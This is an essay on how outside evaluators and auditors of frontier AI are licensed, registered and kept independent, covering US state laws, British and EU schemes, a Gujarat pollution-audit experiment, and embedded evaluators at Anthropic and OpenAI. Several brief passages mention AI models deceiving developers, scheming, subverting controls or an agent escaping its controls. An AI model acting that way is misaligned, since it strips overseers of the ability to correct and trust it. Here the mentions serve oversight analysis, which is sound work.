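The main reason was probably that almost nobody needed the licence. American states generally require one for engineers who offer their services to the public or approve designs for buildings and bridges, but most states exempt employees who work on their own company's products, as most software engineers do. Companies didn't ask for the licence, and no official rejected a program for lacking an engineer's stamp. Candidates also usually needed several years of experience, preferably under a licensed engineer, and few software teams had one.

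*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) reports that every Canadian province and territory reserved the title "software engineer" for people who met its requirements, but each regulated the work differently. The regulators struggled to separate software engineering from ordinary software development. Alberta opened the title to everyone in late 2023.

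Several of these problems would affect AI evaluators. They would have few certified supervisors at first, and the boundary of the job is unclear, since any developer who tries a few prompts on a new model is testing it. The ACM's complaint about missing knowledge is a weaker objection to a certificate in statistics and experimental method, which a board can examine now, than to a certificate that a model is safe. The bigger risk is that too few people would take the examination. Few took the health physicists' first one, but governments soon backed the certificate. Without similar support from governments or large customers, an evaluators' examination could be dropped, as the NCEES one was.

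### Licences for AI engineers

Some academics want to license people who build AI systems as well as those who test them. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the American law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes requiring AI engineers to hold a licence to build commercial products. Engineers would develop technical standards together for each field of use, and the profession would police itself. Sharma wants to prevent harm while engineers are still designing a product, by "wresting control over information and system design away from companies". The security expert Bruce Schneier sees the proposal's appeal in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) but doubts that it is feasible.

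NiFhaolain and colleagues at University College Dublin propose something narrower, a law requiring a licensed "AI Architect" to sign off certain AI systems at several stages of development and deployment. Other people could still do the programming. The architect would carry insurance against negligence claims and answer to a regulator, and a court could remove an architect from the register in a serious case. The architect's legal duties would override the employer's wishes, and dismissing an architect for carrying out those duties could count as wrongful dismissal.

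They point out that 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions require insurance of this kind, and that all 69 involve people's health, safety or rights, which AI can also affect. The comparison is a fair argument for holding somebody responsible, but it doesn't show that licensing reduces harm. The list includes estate agents and auctioneers, and it counts each medical speciality as a separate profession.

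The proposed protection from dismissal is more valuable. A licence alone wouldn't protect an engineer from an employer's pressure, just as certification doesn't protect a health physicist. An architect who could refuse to sign would have bargaining power if the employer couldn't legally release the system without a signature. The company could still look for a more agreeable architect, but the law could make that harder by requiring the second architect to read the first one's written refusal and send it to the regulator.

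The pace of AI is a serious problem for both proposals. One of Schneier's readers argues that licensing works well once a field moves slowly and its practitioners agree on good practice, and that otherwise people have to study outdated skills. NiFhaolain and colleagues think a profession could adapt faster than legislation. That is plausible if the law sets only the duties and a board sets the syllabus. But the architect must be able to judge whether a model is safe, and updating the syllabus faster won't help if nobody knows how to measure that. An honest architect would then sometimes have to say that the evidence was insufficient and refuse to sign.

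Licences also keep out people who could do the work. The harder Texas examination cut the share of Black and Hispanic people among new teachers by 1.9 percentage points without measurable benefits for students. AI safety would also lose some of its red-teamers, who include crowdworkers and experts in unrelated fields and may notice dangers that a computer scientist wouldn't. The Irish proposal mostly avoids this problem because it requires a licence only for signing off a system. Sharma's proposal would cover far more people, and a small company might struggle to hire enough licensed engineers, while a large one could pay for its staff to qualify.

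Another of Schneier's readers warns that every licensed profession becomes a closed shop whose insiders limit supply and charge more. The history of midwifery supports part of this. Doctors blamed midwives for fatal infections and campaigned to restrict them. Studies at the time, however, found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives. The resulting laws nevertheless saved lives. A self-interested profession can support a good rule, but outsiders have to check the results. An AI licensing board could include members from outside the industry and publish how well licensed people did on blind tests. If staff at the leading AI companies wrote the syllabus and marked the examination, they could easily make their own methods the standard that every competitor had to learn.

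Enforcement would be hardest outside ordinary commerce. Anyone can download an open model and modify it at home, and a licensing law in one country doesn't bind engineers in another. A government can still control what companies sell within its borders. NiFhaolain and colleagues suggest using the EU's AI Act to introduce the role of architect, so a foreign company could have to obtain an architect's signature before selling a covered system in Europe. This wouldn't stop a criminal from modifying a model in private, just as medical licensing doesn't stop deliberate poisoning.

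## Government schemes for registering and designating AI auditors

The laws on AI auditors that American states passed in 2026 apply to whoever audits an AI company, usually a firm. None of them sets an examination or creates anything like an engineer's licence. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor. California will keep a register of auditors and give some of them an official designation, and Virginia ordered a study. Britain and the European Union have made different choices. According to Khari Johnson of CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, California and dozens of countries want AI audits to be mandatory, so more laws are likely.

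### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require them to hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The duty applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first meets this definition, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the act, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models when it releases them, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

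The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a qualified auditor in a few lines:

- The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". This includes experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- It must work in line with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
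- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.

The competence rule doesn't specify what counts as technical expertise, how many experts the auditor needs or how long they must have worked there. An accountancy firm that once hired a former red-teamer on contract could argue that it qualified. A small nonprofit evaluator would have difficulty with "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, because its staff may never have used them. The firm and the nonprofit might have to work together.

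An Illinois developer chooses its own auditor without official approval, whereas a hospital has to apply to the NRC before its radiation safety officer can take up the post. Outsiders can judge the developer's choice only afterwards. The auditor's report must list the people who worked on it, describe their conflicts of interest and the method they used, and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

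The auditor is entitled to see everything it reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. But the developer can require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions make sense for a document that describes a weakness in a biological-weapons safeguard, but they also make it harder for an auditor to defend a critical finding a year later.

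The audit covers the company's conduct and doesn't require anyone to test a model. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to spend two days before each release testing whether the model would help with biological weapons. If it runs those tests, it has complied, even if a competent evaluator would need three weeks. The auditor must recommend improvements where it finds material deviations from the act, but it has no duty to judge whether two days was enough.

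The audit could still uncover many problems. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them the power to do so. An auditor could therefore ask for records of the last three times a safety officer recommended delaying a release, and of what happened next.

Auditors in Illinois hold no credential that they could lose for careless work. The law's penalties apply to developers, and only the attorney general can enforce them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of that revenue. A published report of serious failures would probably worry the company more than the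 fine.

### California's register

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026), but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

The first law, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. A covered AI audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, which seems to exclude a developer's own staff. A red-teamer hired to attack a company's chatbot probably wouldn't have to register either, unless the attack was part of checking whether the company had obeyed a law.

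Suppose five former evaluators set up an auditing firm in Sacramento. To register, they would give the agency:

- the firm's name and contact details
- a list of the Californian laws under which it does audits
- any relevant certificates or accreditations
- a description of the firm and its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which refers to any standards the firm applies and explains the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods.

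Under AB 1405, a firm can register without any certificates, and it can black out trade secrets in the procedure it submits. It pays an annual fee, which can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The agency then issues a registration number and publishes the information. The bill doesn't require the agency to examine the founders or check that their procedure works. Because a firm can't work without registering, the scheme has the legal force of a licence, but its entry requirements are those of a register.

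The law is more demanding about how a registered auditor works. The auditor must give the client a signed and dated report covering the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence for them, ways to fix any deficiencies, and whether the client followed its own safety rules. The report must also describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the auditor's access. This last requirement is valuable because an evaluator who had four days with a model, and no access to the version without safeguards, would have to say so in writing. But the client is the only party that must receive the report, whereas Illinois also requires the developer to publish a version of it.

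A registered auditor must keep the report and the documents that support its results for at least ten years. A firm that audited one developer under both states' laws might struggle to do this if the developer restricted the firm's notes.

### The independence rules, and the one that California dropped

AB 1405 bars an auditor from taking on a client if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a relationship. The law also covers three more specific situations.

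An auditor can't evaluate its own work. If the Sacramento firm had designed a company's monitoring system, it couldn't later audit that system.

An audit firm can't assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, the client employed them in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. For example, someone who ran an AI company's biological-weapons filter and left eight months ago would have to wait another four months before auditing the filter, but the rule wouldn't apply to someone who had worked in the company's payroll department.

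People working on an audit can't seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier drafts of the bill would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after finishing the audit. The final version lets them apply as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to do so can still see that a harsh report would hurt her chances, even if she never discusses a job during the audit.

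Dropping the ban was reasonable in one respect, because very few people can do this work, and many of them have worked at a leading AI company or hope to. Some might refuse to become auditors if it barred them for a year from joining their most likely next employer. But the final law doesn't even require an auditor to disclose a later move. The agency could fix this, because the law lets it adopt further standards on independence.

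Licensed accountants must register like everyone else, but the state will treat them as meeting the rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards and the report covers the subjects that AB 1405 requires. This spares them from following two sets of similar rules. The same treatment applies to the requirement that an audit team have the specialised expertise for the job. Accountants' professional code requires competence, but their licensing examination is about accounts, and they may never have seen a model evaluation.

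Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, and a violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the register and referring the case to the attorney general. The auditor must first get written notice and a chance to correct the violation or contest the decision. If the auditor is an accountant in good standing, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

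AB 1405's enforcement rules apply only to registered auditors. A firm that sold covered audits without registering would be breaking the law, but it would have no registration to lose, and the bill sets no fine. The state would presumably have to use its general laws on business conduct.

### Designation under SB 813

The second Californian law, SB 813, creates a voluntary status above registration. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

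An applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and any documents that the agency needs to check the application. The agency must consider at least four things:

1. whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable measures for doing so
2. whether it has staff with enough technical expertise
3. how it finds and manages conflicts of interest
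4. whether it is independent of the companies it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on them.

The company being assessed can pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, though it doesn't stop a disappointed company from hiring a different IVO the following year.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence, and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO may hold a list of working attacks on a model that millions of people use. Each year, an IVO must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and any relevant changes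 in its funding.

SB 813 explicitly lets companies operate without an independent verification organization (IVO). They may still have reason to hire one because a court can consider an audit done to a standard identified under the law, though the audit isn't conclusive. A public authority could also require a designated auditor when it buys an AI system. Health physicists' certificates gained much of their early value from purchasing requirements like this.

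CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that early versions of the bill would have had the attorney general designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Those bodies would have certified AI models as safe and withdrawn the certificate from models that fell short. The final law concerns only the assessor's competence and specifies that the state isn't endorsing any model. This narrower scope is sensible because nobody can yet measure a model's safety well enough to certify it.

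The agency writes the application requirements, so it could add a test that AB 1405 lacks, such as a blind trial on models with hidden faults. SB 813 doesn't require this, but applicants must show competence, and a blind trial would be better evidence of it than a list of former employers.

### Virginia's study

Virginia's HB 797, as introduced in January 2026, would have licensed organisations to act as IVOs, according to VPAP (2026), a record of the state's politics. Organisations would have applied to the state's information technology agency, and an advisory board on AI safety would have helped the agency to license and audit them.

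Legislators replaced the licence with a study. According to Fathom (2026), an organisation that supports IVOs, the measure passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. These large majorities are weak evidence of support for licensing, since a study does not commit legislators to it.

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required the commission to consider the risks from AI systems used in Virginia, whether measurable indicators of those risks exist, what standards and evaluation methods are already available, what other states are doing, and what a scheme would cost. The commission was to examine whether licensing IVOs was feasible, and which agency could manage it, only if it recommended a framework for them. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

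This order of questions resembles the history of radiation protection, which had a unit of measurement and exposure limits long before anyone certified practitioners. A commission that found no good measure of risk would have had a strong reason not to go on to consider licences.

### Britain starts with people

In September 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*. "Assurance" is the British term for checking an AI system and giving others grounds to trust it, including through auditing and evaluation. The roadmap compares three ways to raise the quality of this work.

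The government could support certifying or registering individual AI auditors, certifying their processes (such as a particular way of testing a system for bias), or accrediting the firms that employ them. Britain already has a national accreditation body, UKAS, which assesses laboratories and inspection firms against published standards, much as NIST assesses laboratories that process radiation badges.

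The department decided to start with people, mainly because the other two options require more mature standards. An assessor can't certify a testing process without an agreed description of a good one, and any description written now might soon be obsolete. People are more adaptable because they can apply durable skills to new methods.

Certifying individual auditors doesn't regulate the firms they work for, a weakness that the American laws partly avoid. A well-qualified auditor may work for a firm that depends on one large client, or that gives her two days for a job that needs ten. Rules for firms can cover ownership, fees and record-keeping, which an individual employee doesn't control.

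The roadmap gave the first tasks to a consortium of interested organisations. According to BCS, the consortium is due to work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Under the roadmap, it would also consider what information companies should give outside assessors, since even an excellent evaluator can do little without access. The code and framework would be foundations for a certificate, but some body would still have to write an examination, set experience requirements and find people to mark the answers.

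### Outside evaluators in Europe

The European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models sets criteria for the people who test them, which makes it more relevant to evaluators than most of the American laws. Companies that sign it agree that, with some exceptions, outside evaluators will test a model for each systemic risk in addition to the company's own tests.

Under the code, outside evaluators are adequately qualified if they have significant expertise in the risk concerned, have skill and experience in evaluating models, keep information secure, and agree to protect confidential material. The code's examples of suitable backgrounds for an evaluation team include a doctorate or recognised publications in a relevant field, having designed a widely used evaluation for the risk, or three years of relevant practical experience. An experienced virologist and an engineer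 who has built cyberattack tests could both qualify without sitting an examination, and the company decides whether they do.

A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The code suggests, for example, a public call open for 20 working days. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic because some risks have very few specialists, but it also gives a reluctant company some room to decide that nobody who applied was good enough. That would be harder to argue if many of the applicants held a recognised certificate.

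The AI Act has a separate route in which the European Commission, rather than the company, chooses the evaluator. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. They must have relevant scientific or technical expertise, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

The table compares the schemes with the accreditation of American badge laboratories.

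| Scheme | What is tested or checked | Who checks | What the auditor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | General competence and independence; no test | The developer | No credential |
| California AB 1405 | Disclosures and conduct; no test | State agency, or accountancy board for accountants | Registration |
| California SB 813 | Qualifications, methods, staff and independence; criteria due by 2028 | State agency | Designation |
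| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing; the law ordered a study | – | – |
| British roadmap | Ethics and skills, if a certificate follows | Not settled | Not settled |
| European code | Expertise, experience, security and confidentiality; no test | The developer | No credential |
| Badge laboratories | Readings of doses known to the tester, and a site visit | NIST | Accreditation |

### Registering auditors before standards exist

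One objection to California's register is that it will list auditors before anyone has settled how to audit an AI system. AB 1405 appears to allow for this, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where there are none, a firm follows its own procedure and still signs a statement that the audit met the law's requirements.

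Customers may think registration means more than it does. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must display their registration numbers in advertisements, and the law doesn't require the disclaimer to appear there. Frey made a similar complaint about the registration of medical physicists.

Webster (2026), in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, reported in June that the sponsors of the two Californian laws expected them to establish safety standards for independent assessments. The timetable helps their case, because the agency must publish its criteria for IVOs a year before registration becomes compulsory. The agency must also convene working groups on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

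The final laws, however, do less than their sponsors promised. One draft of SB 813 would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems. Under the version that passed, the agency instead considers existing standards when it decides who can be an IVO. Ordinary registered auditors don't have to meet the criteria for IVOs, although the agency could impose similar ones by regulation.

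A stronger defence is that waiting is risky too. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's earlier law SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that rules made too early may entrench policies that don't work, while rules made too late leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 addresses this by making companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. The register could provide similar evidence about auditing. Once dozens of firms have published their procedures, a standards body can compare them, and complaints will reveal some of the ways audits go wrong.

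Radiation badge laboratories offer some support for this view, since they sold their services long before anyone accredited them. But their problems became clear only when they were tested against known doses, and about half failed at first. If half the auditors on a register would fail a comparable test, a register that collects only descriptions of methods could run for decades without revealing it.

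Audits in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028, which is the deadline for California's criteria and a year before California's register has to open. The first Illinois auditors may therefore have to work without either. A developer that wanted a credible audit could ask its auditor to meet California's criteria anyway, and Illinois could later write them into its own law.

### The bill to put evaluators inside AI companies

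California may soon go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, which relies mainly on companies publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. It is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. Much of what the public knows about these incidents came from companies that chose to disclose them.

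The requirement for embedded evaluators would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. They would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the present figure. He strongly endorses the bill but thinks its technical problems will need fixing.

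AB 1 is still a proposal. Legislators will consider it in the session that begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Its backers include the state's attorney general, and Mowshowitz reports that several employees of leading AI companies have spoken in favour of it.

State assignment would reduce developers' power over their evaluators. An Illinois developer can replace an auditor it finds too strict, and the companies that have voluntarily let evaluators inside negotiated the terms. AB 1 would also let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical incident, so a state evaluator who saw an agent escaping its controls could alert an office with the power to intervene, as a radiation safety officer can alert the NRC.

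The state would then have to decide whom to send into AI companies. An evaluator with government authority needs to understand a company's systems at least well enough to know when its engineers are wrong. AB 1405's register won't identify such people, but SB 813's designation might, if the agency makes applicants prove that they can find faults.

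## Independence of outside evaluators

Under AB 1, the state would choose the evaluators who work inside AI companies. The companies now choose them and control much of what evaluators need to do the job.

An evaluator's independence depends on who selects the evaluator, who pays, who grants access, who controls what the evaluator publishes, and who can end the contract or damage the evaluator's career. An evaluator can be independent in one of these respects but not in another. For instance, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But companies give it access to their models and free use of them, and a company that disliked a report could withdraw both.

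Money is a bigger problem for other evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many are so small that they could become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The best evidence on how much such dependence matters comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, began requiring highly polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits the factory three times, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

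The rules for auditors were strict. Members of each four-person team needed science or engineering degrees, and the regulator recertified the team every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. However, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant would cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

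Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 factories, most of them textile plants. They left about half under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
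3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of these factories as over the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys. In the repeat readings, 59 per cent were over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to satisfy the regulator without looking suspicious.

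Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 28.8 per cent of readings as legal. The four changes cut this by 23.4 percentage points:

28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4 per cent

That is a fall of about four-fifths. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the factories in the new scheme, so better auditors don't explain the fall.

About six months after the last audits, the factories in the new scheme also had lower emissions than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants had improved most. Factories had good reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten of them in the year before the study.

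Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the new scheme got all of them. They argue that the changes depended on each other. A factory could still bribe an auditor paid from a central fund if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating the readings would achieve less if the factory could keep hiring the most lenient auditor. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. An AI evaluator's judgement is harder to check than a dust reading, although a second evaluator can rerun a test on the same version of a model.

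All the auditors in this study were already certified. Certification gave the researchers a list of qualified firms to draw from, but it had not made the firms honest. Certification of AI evaluators could have the same weakness if AI companies continue to choose who evaluates them.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work.

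Six METR evaluators use Anthropic's equipment and offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

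On 5 November, METR published its first results from this arrangement, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its overall conclusions about risk and to say where redactions had affected them, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Redactions with a narrow purpose can therefore still remove most of what an outsider would want to check. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's earlier study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

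METR's access did give the public new information about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic had published a report stating that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but someone who had read only the public version couldn't have known how close that estimate was to two.

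METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic about whether its July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR thought they plausibly already had, though it accepted that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

The disagreement is some evidence against METR's harshest critics. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would usually have to step aside.

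Gyges wrote in September, before METR published these findings. The findings show that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, at least on a point that didn't require the company to stop anything. Nobody yet knows what either would do if METR concluded that Anthropic should halt a profitable training run.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each organisation has an agreed scope and can publish its findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

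Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

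Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

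Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because some of the worst incidents have involved models that customers couldn't yet use. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. If Transluce found an unreleased model deceiving its developers, it could tell the committee but not the public.

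Goodfire's independence is the hardest to assess. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor whose owners might one day sell to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest, even if no money has changed hands.

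Critics told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

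Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors, though he agrees that the promise remains unmet. The agreements do at least let assessors describe the limits on their work, so readers of Apollo's report will be able to tell which questions Apollo investigated and which it couldn't.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. For example, an engineer could mention over lunch that their team skipped a test because of a deadline, which an evaluator might not learn from searching a million logged conversations.

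On 9 October 2026, five weeks before the agreements, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three reject this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

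Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing exactly what the researchers disclosed. A company has to be able to discipline people who leak its secrets, even to a well-meaning evaluator. But the dismissals can discourage other employees whichever account is correct, because people who don't know what they may disclose will probably disclose less than they're allowed to. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already chilled open disagreement about safety.

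The new agreements set clearer limits, which favour the company. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an approved employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

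The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, since engineers can be mistaken and a public report shouldn't be based on rumour. The approval rule is harder to defend, because an engineer couldn't report that a manager had hidden a test result without the employer knowing. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

California's SB 53 may not protect such an engineer, because it covers reports to a manager or the authorities but not to a private evaluator. Lawmakers could extend the protection to reports made to designated evaluators.

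### A small field

METR is evaluating both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in early 2026 it also studied Google and Meta. The people who can do this work tend to know each other, and many have worked for both evaluators and AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. When Korbak and Balesni co-wrote a paper on monitoring AI models' reasoning in July 2025, Korbak was at AISI, the British government institute, and Balesni was at Apollo. Both later joined OpenAI.

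When staff move between AI companies and outside evaluators, the evaluators gain inside knowledge. A former OpenAI engineer, for example, knows where to look for the logs and which explanations to doubt. But an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to be lenient with the company, and one who used to work there may be reluctant to embarrass friends.

Outside evaluators can also become too involved in a client's work. Apollo and OpenAI have worked together to test methods meant to stop models from scheming against their developers. If those methods prove faulty, Apollo may have to report a weakness its own earlier tests missed.

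The usual remedies need more evaluators than AI has. Gujarat's three-year limit was workable because 42 audit firms took part in the first year of the experiment. A similar limit in AI would soon force companies to replace METR with a less capable evaluator. Random assignment also works poorly with only three or four evaluators, especially if just one of them understands biological weapons.

A certificate could help by bringing more people into the field. An authority that assigned evaluators would need a list of competent ones, and an examination that tested candidates on finding hidden faults could identify competent people who had never worked at a leading AI company. The certificate would also make it harder for a developer to claim that only its preferred evaluator was qualified.

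### Access and distance

Some dangers are visible only from inside the company developing the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. An evaluator who first sees a model a week before its release couldn't have stopped the developer's staff from using a dangerous version months earlier.

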